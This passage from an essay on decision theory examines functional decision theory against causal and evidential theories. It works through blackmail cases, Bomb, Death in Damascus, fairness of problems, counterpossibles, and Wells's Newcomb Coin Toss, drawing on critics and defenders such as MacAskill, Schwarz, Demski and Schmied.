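so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give an error rate of 0.0009, or 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and FDT recommends it. They then say that FDT recommends paying if the error rate is "0.011%". This must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110. An error rate of 0.11%, at which it costs $1,100, would fit what they say.

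At the rate of 0.09%, nine refusers in ten thousand receive the letter anyway. Each loses $1,000,000 when she could have paid $1,000, and she knows this as she holds the letter. The nine lose $9 million in total, whereas ten thousand payers would lose $10 million. Parfit thought it obvious that his islander should hand over the coconut in a similar situation, and critics of FDT later made the point more forcefully with a case called Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the result because refusers do better as a group.

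In the first version of the case, from Soares and Fallenstein, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million. Refusing is better on average unless the blackmailer wrongly targets at least two refusers in three. When the demand is this large compared with the threatened loss, FDT's advice hardly depends on how accurately the blackmailer picks targets.

With the smaller demand, whether the agent should pay depends on what she believed before the letter came. If she thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that the blackmailer sends letters to everyone, she should pay. If she knows that she refuses, receiving a letter is good evidence of such a blackmailer, but under FDT she cannot use it to raise the error rate in her calculation. She is like the updateless agent who must weigh Omega against No-mega using her prior.

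### A letter that brings only news

EDT and CDT agree about mechanical blackmail but disagree about XOR blackmail. In this case, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. "XOR" means "exactly one of the two" in logic. The agent has just received the letter, which explains all this.

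Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites and refusing is conclusive evidence that she has them. So under EDT,

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and she pays. Under CDT, she has termites with some probability t whatever she does, so paying just costs her another $1,000.

FDT also recommends refusing, but through a different calculation. An agent who would pay gets the letter only when her house is sound, while one who would refuse gets it only when she has termites. The two outputs are therefore worth

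Pay: −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t)

Refuse: −$1,000,000 × t

Levinstein and Soares subtract $1,000 from the payer's outcome even when there are termites, although she would not receive a letter in that case. This makes paying look slightly worse than it is but does not change the verdict.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million and has a 0.4% chance of being true, and the payment requested in the letter is $100 million. A follower of EDT, who pays, can expect to lose 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million, while an agent who refuses can expect to lose $0.6 million.

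The tickle defence does not help here, because a follower of EDT pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly. But she can point out that among people with the same evidence as her, who have all received a termite letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Refusers do better only if we also count people who receive no letter.

Before any letter arrived, she too would have preferred to be a refuser, since being one is no evidence of termites. Under Meacham's evidential rule, which evaluates strategies using the agent's initial beliefs, she would therefore refuse. XOR blackmail is a strong case against EDT as its followers normally apply it, but it may be more an objection to judging acts by the evidence the agent has when she chooses than to evidential reasoning in general.

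### Death on Mount Olympus

To argue against CDT, Levinstein and Soares wanted cases that would divide people less than Newcomb's problem. They returned to the case in which Death has predicted whether he will meet a man in Damascus or in Aleppo. This time they made Death infallible and valued the man's life at $1,000.

In a case from Ahmed, the traveller can pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose his city. Death cannot predict the toss, so the coin gives him a 50% chance of survival, and without it he is certain to die. But on the versions of CDT that Levinstein and Soares discuss, he should not buy the coin. He treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so at least one city always seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better. He therefore values going there at $500 or more, and using the coin at $500 − $1 = $499.

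Levinstein and Soares accept that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case they consider harder for CDT to handle. In this case, the traveller can also climb Mount Olympus, at a cost of $1,001. If he dies there, he can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
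| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In each column, climbing is worse than either of the other choices, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever the traveller goes, so only the $0, $0 and $500 on the diagonal can happen, and under FDT he climbs to get the $500.

Given what can actually happen, this is an easy choice, and it puts real pressure on the idea that dominance should settle Newcomb's problem.

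But a follower of EDT also climbs, and so would a follower of Meacham's evidential rule, who also refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives. Supporters of FDT seem to need a case like the smoking lesion to distinguish FDT from Meacham's rule, but Yudkowsky and Soares would rather abandon that case.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory, including FDT, could do best in every problem. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Followers of FDT would get nothing in either case, but this is weak evidence of how well they make decisions.

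They claim instead that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) counts it as fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X, but unfair to pay $10 only to those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet, since that rewards a way of deciding rather than a choice.

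By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair. The predictor fills the boxes according to the choice it expects, whatever the reasons for that choice, so a follower of CDT could get the million if she were predictably going to take one box. This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality, but it doesn't address the two-boxers' point that the boxes are already filled when she chooses.

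In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems to meet the definition. Yet a follower of FDT always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. They consider the problem unfair to the follower of FDT, and would compare her result with that of a follower of CDT who must act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

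The claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to test without a definition of "fair", because its supporters could call any problem it loses unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They say they would prefer a general measure for comparing theories, and that they do not know whether FDT is optimal or even how to define optimality formally.

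### Supposing the impossible

A function has only one output for a given input. If an agent's decision function returns "one box", its returning "both boxes" is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equaling 3,159. But FDT requires the agent to work out what would follow if it did. MIRI compares this to asking how the world would look if a number other than 3 were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}.

Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of them. In their worked examples, they simply draw the diagram that shows what depends on the function. Pearl had explained how to discover causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also calls this the theory's biggest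 open problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians routinely reason about what would follow from a conjecture that may be impossible, and people have some ability to think about how others predict them. They also argue that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, a follower of CDT can take only one act, yet she compares it with acts she was never going to perform. The parallel is imperfect, because a world in which she acts differently is at least logically consistent.

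Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs an account of when two functions are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a day at the gym at $1,000. Under CDT she always skips, because one visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for fitness. Under FDT she goes, because she will face a similar decision next week and should expect to decide it the same way. But next week she may be more tired or busier, so her function will receive a different input, and FDT does not specify how different the inputs can be before the two decisions stop varying together. Critics have since argued that there is often no fact about which function a person or a predictor is computing.

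Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but his *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* offers FDT some help. He points out that "my decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure I would be using in the situation I am imagining. Supposing that it returns "both boxes" then means supposing that I use a different procedure, which is possible. Only an agent who is certain which function she computes has to suppose something impossible, and few people are certain of this. A program that can read its own source code may have to, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect programs to face problems like Newcomb's often, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. Kocurek thinks existing accounts of counterpossibles could handle even these cases, though which account is best remains open.

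His suggestion works for a predictor who has examined the agent, since the predictor would have found a different procedure if the agent had used one. It is less clear that it works for the psychological twins Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce their theory, because if one twin had used a different procedure, the other might not have.

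## Since 2018: the objections to functional decision theory

Supporters of FDT have not yet explained how to suppose that a function returns an output it never returns. Critics have complained about this, but their best-known objections concern cases where both sides largely agree on what FDT recommends. Schwarz raised several of these objections in 2018.

*On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of the blackmail case, in which Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse to pay, where the blackmailer wants only $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and she will keep quiet if you pay her once. She predicts very reliably, though not perfectly, who will pay. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing will not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT you should refuse, because people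 who refuse are seldom blackmailed.

A reader of his post objected that even under FDT you should pay if the demand is small enough. Using the reader's figures, let exposure cost you $100,000, and suppose the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse. Then

Pay: −$1

Refuse: e × (−$100,000)

so refusing is better only if e is less than one in 100,000. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, which is all his example needs. If she wrongly approaches one refuser in a million, the average results are

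| | People who pay | People who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who receive the demand | −$1 | −$100,000 |
| Among everyone she considers approaching | −$1 | −$0.10 |

Schwarz grants that the second row matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that maximizes its lifetime utility, but he does not think it tests a theory of rational choice. He would rather ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them. By that measure, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can defend its verdict on the $1 from neutral premises.

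He and another reader also devised a version with everyday stakes. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what FDT would recommend he do on Friday, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it recommended keeping the money. Under FDT, he must compare the $11 he has left if he returns the $9 with the $10 he would have had if FDT recommended keeping it. He should therefore return the $9 under FDT, even though he already has the full $20.

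### Fathers, pride and caring about others

Schwarz's strangest case, Procreation, uses the fact that FDT counts everything that depends on a decision function, including what other people who share the function have done. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Using made-up figures, let a happy life be worth 100 to him, a miserable one 80 and not existing 0, and let s be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Then

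Have children: 80

Have none: (1 − s) × 100

Under FDT, he should have children if s is more than 20%. A follower of CDT with the same father has no children and lives happily.

One reader objected that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because the father's own existence did not depend on the answer. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, since the follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a bad life and none. In Joyce's example, Rachel gave the same kind of answer when Irene asked her why she wasn't rich. Supporters of FDT can dispute Procreation more easily than the $1 blackmail, because they have never settled when a father and son count as running the same function.

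Schwarz accepts that people who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins often do well, and that evolution may have favoured them. But he thinks a designer could get the same behaviour from a CDT agent by changing what it wants. In his version of the twins' dilemma, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will add the two sentences together.

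| Total years | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 10 |
| Confess | 10 | 10 |

Silence is never worse and sometimes much better, so under CDT she stays silent. Likewise, a man who would rather bring down his blackmailer than submit to her has a causal reason not to pay. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem almost never comes up.

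A reader complained that Schwarz's proposal gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. The complaint is fair for the original cases. Yudkowsky and Soares had already counted the hitchhiker's guilt in her payoffs, so a hitchhiker who cares more about the driver faces a different problem. But the proposal weakens any argument for FDT from the success of trustworthy people, since they may simply want different things.

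### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the example that critics now use most, called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and you have to pay $100 to take it. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

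Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death. Before the predictor does anything, the two policies are worth

Take Right: −$100

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × (−D)

Taking Left is the better policy unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Few people act as if their lives were worth that much. Anyone who would cross a busy road to collect $100 accepts a far greater risk of a painful death for the same money.

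In front of the bomb, the calculation is

Take Right: −$100

Take Left: −D

and the predictor's error rate no longer appears in it. Under CDT and EDT you should take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT requires you to take Left, because if your algorithm had returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option will bring her should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible theory must respect this principle, since nobody needs expected utility theory when nothing is uncertain. One objection is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain. MacAskill replies that a person is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that he could restate the principle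 for near-certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs is less neutral than it looks. At the cash machine, Parfit's hitchhiker knows that paying will leave her at −$1,000 and refusing at $0, so the principle requires her to refuse. It also requires someone who can see into both of Newcomb's boxes to take both. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already rejected the principle, so citing it in Bomb gives them no new reason to accept it.

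Bomb is still a harder case for FDT than the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker pays after her policy has saved her life, while the person who takes Left burns to death for a policy that has brought her nothing. Her position is closer to that of Kavka's small country, which has to fight a ruinous war because its threat failed. By Gauthier's 1994 test, the hitchhiker should keep her commitment, because she is better off than if she had never made it. Someone who had committed herself to Left should drop the commitment on seeing the bomb, because without it she would have lost only $100. So a person can reject FDT's verdict in Bomb and still hold that the hitchhiker should pay. Rejecting the verdict will cost her $100 in Bomb, since the predictor will foresee that she would take Right.

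Some of the example's force may come from its high stakes. If the bomb were a $5,000 fine and the predictor were wrong once in a hundred times, always taking Left would cost $50 on average and always taking Right would cost $100. But someone who sees the fine in Left would lose $4,900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. The policy and the act conflict in the same way, and sticking to the policy looks less insane.

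### How people come to face a bomb

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He argues that a decision problem should always specify how agents predictably come to be in it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should score policies by their expected utility under the probabilities the construction supplies. In Bomb these include the predictor's error rate, so the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a person who takes Left does better than a person who takes Right. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and complains that the bet looks irrational now that the dice have landed.

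MacAskill had objected to judging choices by an earlier prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and learned you prefer hummus. He argued that if you judge by your prior, you should order avocado. Demski answered that you use the prior to evaluate policies, and that the best policy is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Demski's answer is correct, and Dai gave the same answer with his urn of red and white balls.

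The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. A gambler who complains has already lost her stake, whereas the person facing the bomb can still save her life by paying $100. If casinos let people withdraw their bets after seeing the dice, a gambler would need some further reason to leave a losing bet on the table. Demski's reason for taking Left is that a predictor foresaw what the person would do, but she already knows what it predicted, and she knows that the prediction was wrong if she takes Left.

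Demski also refers to MIRI's dialogue *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), whose title describes another defence of FDT. With a perfect predictor, a follower of FDT could never face the bomb, so her bad outcome would be impossible. One of Schwarz's readers made the same defence against his cases. Schwarz replied that his predictors were all fallible. MacAskill's is too, so the defence does not apply. A participant in the dialogue suggested a more modest role for FDT. On this view, the fault lies in how people describe problems that involve very good predictors, not in their decision theories, and FDT shows how to turn such problems into games that standard methods can solve.

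### What the simulated person saw

Bomb doesn't specify whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb in Left when it made its choice. A commenter on MacAskill's post asked about this, and the right choice depends on it. Whether or not the simulation saw a bomb, you should take Left if you find it empty, so the only question is what to do if you find a bomb there.

| Your response to a bomb | The simulation saw no bomb | The simulation saw a bomb |
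|---|---|---|
| Take Right | 10⁻²⁴ × (−$100) | about −$100 |
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × (−D) | 10⁻²⁴ × (−D) |

If the simulation saw no bomb, it took Left, regardless of what you would do if you saw one. So a bomb can be there only if the predictor made a mistake, and your willingness to burn gains you nothing. Taking Right is then better under every theory, including UDT. MacAskill's objection depends on the version in which the simulation also saw a bomb.

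*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post from August 2025, uses that version to defend FDT, arguing that MacAskill is wrong to say you would take Left "in the full knowledge" that you will burn. The simulation sees whatever you see, so you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real you $100.

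The post supports this with a case called Identical Rooms. A fair coin determines which of two identical white rooms you wake in. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Asking whether you should take it if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because you have no way of knowing that it did. The post argues that people who ask what you should do once you know there is a bomb make the same mistake.

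This is a good reply if the predictor ran a conscious simulation and you care what happens to the real you. The commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that someone who cares only about herself would reason differently. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so the choice does not matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right. Another commenter answered that even she would have bound herself to Left before opening her eyes. But she did not do so, and the first commenter was unsure how to persuade her to act now as if she had.

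The argument also works best for someone who already expects to take Left. The real version of such a person almost never sees a bomb, so if she sees one, she can be nearly certain that she is the simulation. But if she expects to take Right, the real version of her sees a bomb almost every time, so she should think she is about equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then give her roughly an even chance of burning, and she would pay $100 to avoid that even if she cares about the real version of herself.

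Readers of the 2025 post raised a simpler objection. If the predictor analysed your brain without running a simulation, you would have no reason to suspect that you are simulated, yet FDT still seems to recommend Left. If so, the possibility of being a simulation cannot be what justifies taking Left.

The note can contradict the predictor's error rate. If she always leaves a truthful note, someone who always does the opposite of what it predicts makes her wrong every time. One reader concluded that an FDT analysis must specify how often notes appear and how often they are true, and that FDT recommends Right for most values of these figures. That makes MacAskill's original wording a poor test of FDT, but a critic can keep the objection by stipulating that the predictor considered only what you would do on seeing a bomb, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

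### Right acts and useful procedures

MacAskill has a more general answer to the claim that followers of FDT get more utility. He borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, the standard an act must meet to be right, and a decision procedure, a method for choosing acts. The criterion of success in chess is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying and being kind to her friends than by calculating the effects of everything she does.

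On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then call an act right if it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria that assess acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals of FDT. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. For example, nobody should want a daughter to follow FDT in a country that burns people at the stake for following it. In practice, none of the three theories would be the best procedure, because a human brain could not carry out their calculations from moment to moment.

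In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived a similar point using Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's problem in which the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply from July, argues that FDT loses there only if the demon deceives the simulated agent about which problem she is in. If she knows that Newcomb's Revenge is possible and that only her answer to it counts, she takes both boxes in the simulation and in reality, and gets $1,001,000. If we allow deception, we can also invent "Newcomb's Apology", in which the demon secretly rewards those who would take one box. Followers of FDT then get $1,001,000 and followers of CDT get $1,000. According to the post, such cases cancel out, so we should compare the theories on the fair problems. But the cases cancel out only if they are equally likely, which is a claim about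 the world, as MacAskill said.

MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies the causal standard to everything we might assess, so the right act and the right character are each the one that causes the best results. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act for a person who should nevertheless be someone who cooperates, provided that others can tell what she is like or that she will play many times. Similarly, the hitchhiker should be a person who pays, although the right act at the cash machine is to leave without paying. Parfit held much the same view, but MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because it is the disposition that is rational and the resulting act that is irrational.

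Like Parfit's view, this answers the argument about parents who would want their daughter to follow FDT. But it mostly restates the dispute with someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay. Demski grants that defenders of FDT conflate these levels, but says they do so deliberately, because they believe the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should choose the best act. Distinguishing the levels clarifies their claim but doesn't refute it.

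Demski tries to use global CDT against MacAskill, who proposed it, by applying it to one more thing, the output that an algorithm gives for a particular input. He argues that the best output in Bomb is "Left". If he is right, global CDT implies that the best output is Left but the best act is Right, and the person choosing a box cannot do both. MacAskill could reply that her output now cannot affect a simulation that ended long ago. Causal theorists will accept that reply but followers of FDT will not, so it would not settle the dispute.

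Global CDT also does not help someone who never had the chance to form the useful disposition. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes this objection using Nesov's case of the coin that has already landed. Once the agent knows that the coin was always going to land tails, neither paying nor being the sort of person who pays causes anything good. MacAskill can reply that she should refuse, so the objection matters only to people who already want a theory under which she pays.

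### Predictors without copies

MacAskill doubts that FDT would recommend one-boxing often enough to satisfy its own supporters. A predictor might not run your algorithm at all, but rely on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or that you have trouble resisting anything green. Her prediction then has no connection with your decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when the predictor looks at eye colour. Yet people who favour one-boxing seldom ask how the predictor works. Demski agrees that FDT recommends two-boxing with crude predictors but denies that this is a defect.

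A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* applied the point to Parfit's hitchhiker. A human driver reads the traveller's face and does not run his algorithm, so on this view FDT would not recommend paying the driver. This would weaken the case for FDT, because the hitchhiker is the most realistic example in its favour. A defender of FDT can reply that in Parfit's own story the traveller blushes because he knows that he will not pay, and he knows this from working out what he will decide. The blush therefore depends on the traveller's decision procedure, although the driver has no copy of it.

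MacAskill also worries about where FDT should draw the line between predictors. In a series that runs from a gene that fills the box to a being that models your reasoning, a tiny physical change should at some point switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Demski answers that every theory has switching points, since a slight change in the payoffs can alter which act is best. But when a slight change in payoffs causes the switch, the two acts are almost equally good, whereas in MacAskill's series they may differ by a million dollars. Supporters of FDT can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow for predictors who sometimes make mistakes.

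His deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm anything is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". No physical fact settles which it means. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how we choose to read her symbols, and under a loose enough reading some part of the American economy might be running it too.

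Demski replies that he needs facts about computation anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, another post from July 2026, tries to manage without them. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can construct and test a relabelling that turns one into the other. In symbols, let f be the agent's rule for turning inputs into outputs, and φ a reversible relabelling of both. Another process g matches f if

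g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

that is, if translating g's input, applying f and translating the result back always gives g's output. Our calculator and the foreign one pass this test, because adding or removing the minus sign turns each into the other.

The agent first works out what to do under CDT. She then looks for processes that probably match her own way of deciding, using ordinary methods such as inspecting code or comparing outputs on many inputs. For each match, she finds the rule that would serve her best if the matching process followed it too, allowing for the chance that the match is spurious. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats her causal choice, and otherwise follows CDT. She therefore takes one box if the predictor simulates her, takes both if the predictor checks for a gene, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. She doesn't need to consider the American economy unless someone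 shows her a match there that she could use.

This makes FDT's advice much more definite where agents can inspect one another, as programs sometimes can, but it offers less to the hitchhiker. According to the post, its agent would usually take both boxes against a shrewd human judge with limited insight, and the judge would foresee this. The post's suggestion for a human hitchhiker is that she might have to make herself genuinely willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver. If she succeeds, she has changed what she wants, and Schwarz's caring follower of CDT would pay for the same reason.

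FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it also still has the problem of supposing something impossible. Schwarz pointed out that when mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If we suppose that the agent's function returns "both boxes" when it cannot, it follows that the second box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. He suggested supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

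### Ransom notes and the great commitment

*Pragmatic FDT* defends taking the bomb by comparing it to refusing to pay a ransom. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100. Attacking a company that won't pay only costs him money and attracts the police, so he predicts which companies will refuse and leaves them alone. Once in a trillion trillion times, he attacks a refuser by mistake, and the company loses its data. The post treats this as the kind of loss, familiar from game theory, that a good policy can bring. It says that critics judge the branch in which the loss occurs, while defenders judge the whole policy. Its author doubts that the word "rational" settles which side is correct.

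The comparison is useful, but it adds a motive that MacAskill left out. An extortionist attacks because people pay, so refusing seems like standing up to him. Real companies also have to think about the next criminal. The predictor in Bomb is dead, wanted nothing, and has no successors. Someone who admires the company may be responding to features that Bomb was designed to exclude.

Schmied prefers to concede the word "rational" to the critics. Everyone agrees that binding yourself before a predictor acts can be beneficial, so he proposes a single, permanent commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the "great commitment" and thinks people can make it by a change of heart, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before. A person who has made it takes Left in his version of Bomb, where the alternative is a few hours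 cleaning up glitter. She is reluctant, but does so because she would feel that she had betrayed her past self otherwise.

Schmied describes the great commitment as good by definition, but a follower of CDT should not agree. She gains from committing herself only if someone has yet to predict her or will respond to what she becomes. If the predictor examined her last week, promising today to do what she would have wanted last month to bind herself to do can cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. She would make a narrower commitment that excludes predictions already made. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell the two commitments apart. That is probably true, but it defends the great commitment only as a convenient habit, not as good by definition.

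As Schmied says, it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb. If an agent could, she has bound herself, and causal theorists have always approved of that. If she finds that she is still free to take Right, Schmied's account gives her only loyalty to her past self as a reason to burn, and she may not value that loyalty enough to do so.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, objected in the comments that Schmied was conceding too much. Dai would not accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational until we had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied does not dispute that aim. He offers his framing as a way to begin a conversation with sceptics, and says that it ultimately fails. A reader told Schmied that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, just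 as the best moral rules sometimes require an act that is not the best. Schmied answered that supporters of FDT make a much stranger claim, that taking Left is itself the correct act. He thinks they are right but have not properly explained why. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the explanation requires metaphysical commitments, which he defends.

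## Since 2018: what a fair comparison of riches would be

In both Bomb and Schwarz's $1 blackmail case, each side can point to a group in which its own followers end up richer. Before using riches to judge a theory, we need to know which people to compare and what has to be the same about them.

A natural rule is that a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances differ in nothing except their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. This rule doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because "make a difference to" can be read in two ways. Most one-boxers have a million dollars in their second box, and most two-boxers do not. If a choice makes a difference only to what it causes, the two groups are in different circumstances and comparing them is unfair. We should instead compare people whose second boxes have the same contents, and among them two-boxers are $1,000 richer. But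 if a choice also makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, the contents of the box are not a separate circumstance. It is then fair to compare all one-boxers with all two-boxers, and one-boxers are $979,000 richer on average.

We can't choose between these readings of "make a difference" without choosing between CDT and EDT, so the argument from riches leads back to the original disagreement, much as Lewis reported in 1981. The argument could still be useful if someone found a case in which followers of both theories had equally good circumstances on either reading and one group ended up poorer.

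### Opportunities and decisions

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), claims to have found such a case. He first distinguishes people who do well because of their opportunities from those who do well because of their decisions. His game Bluecomb uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the second box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes only the second box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue usually gets $1,000,000 and Green usually gets $1,000, although Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time and Green takes everything she is offered.

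A follower of EDT who knows her eye colour would also take both boxes in Bluecomb, because she learns nothing new about her eyes from her choice. But if blue-eyed people tended to follow an "insane" theory that recommends taking one box, its followers would be far richer than everyone else, and nobody would count this in its favour.

Wells treats the argument from riches as an inference to the best explanation, in which EDT's better advice is supposed to explain why one-boxers are richer. He suggests another explanation. The predictor might scan each player's brain for a property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers would then be richer because people with E usually get a chance to win a million. A follower of FDT will want to know what E is, because if the scan detects how the player reasons, the prediction depends on her decision procedure, unlike the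 observer's judgement of her eyes.

He still thinks riches can be evidence of rationality. In his next game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Both groups find the cheque equally often, so the payers' worse results are good evidence that they choose badly.

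### A coin, a light and a fee

Wells then adds to this game a predictor that does not affect what is in the box. The new game, Newcomb Coin Toss, goes as follows.

1. A fair coin determines whether the box contains the cheque or the bill.
2. A reliable predictor predicts whether the player will buy the box or take it free.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he predicts that she will take it free. He turns it off if the box holds the bill and he predicts that she will buy. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide.
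4. The player looks at the light or pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it.
5. She buys the box for $3,000 or takes it free.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and the player sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, he must have predicted this, and he never turns the light on for a buyer whose box holds the bill. Buying therefore guarantees her the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. If she takes the box free, the chance of the cheque is two in three, so her expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second column.

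| Evidential value after looking | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Buying is about $333 better in both columns, so a follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whatever she sees. Before she looks, however, she hopes that she won't buy it. At that point her choice is no evidence about the coin, so buying is worth −$2,000 and taking the box free is worth $1,000. She can foresee that she will buy the box if she sees the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000.

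A follower of CDT looks at the light and, whatever it shows, takes the box for free, because paying for it always leaves her $3,000 worse off. She gains $1,000 on average. Followers of the two theories find the cheque equally often, and buying the box or paying the fee doesn't make the cheque any more or less likely. Wells concludes that EDT's followers are poor because of their decisions, and says "goodbye to evidential decision theory". With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they make the same choices.

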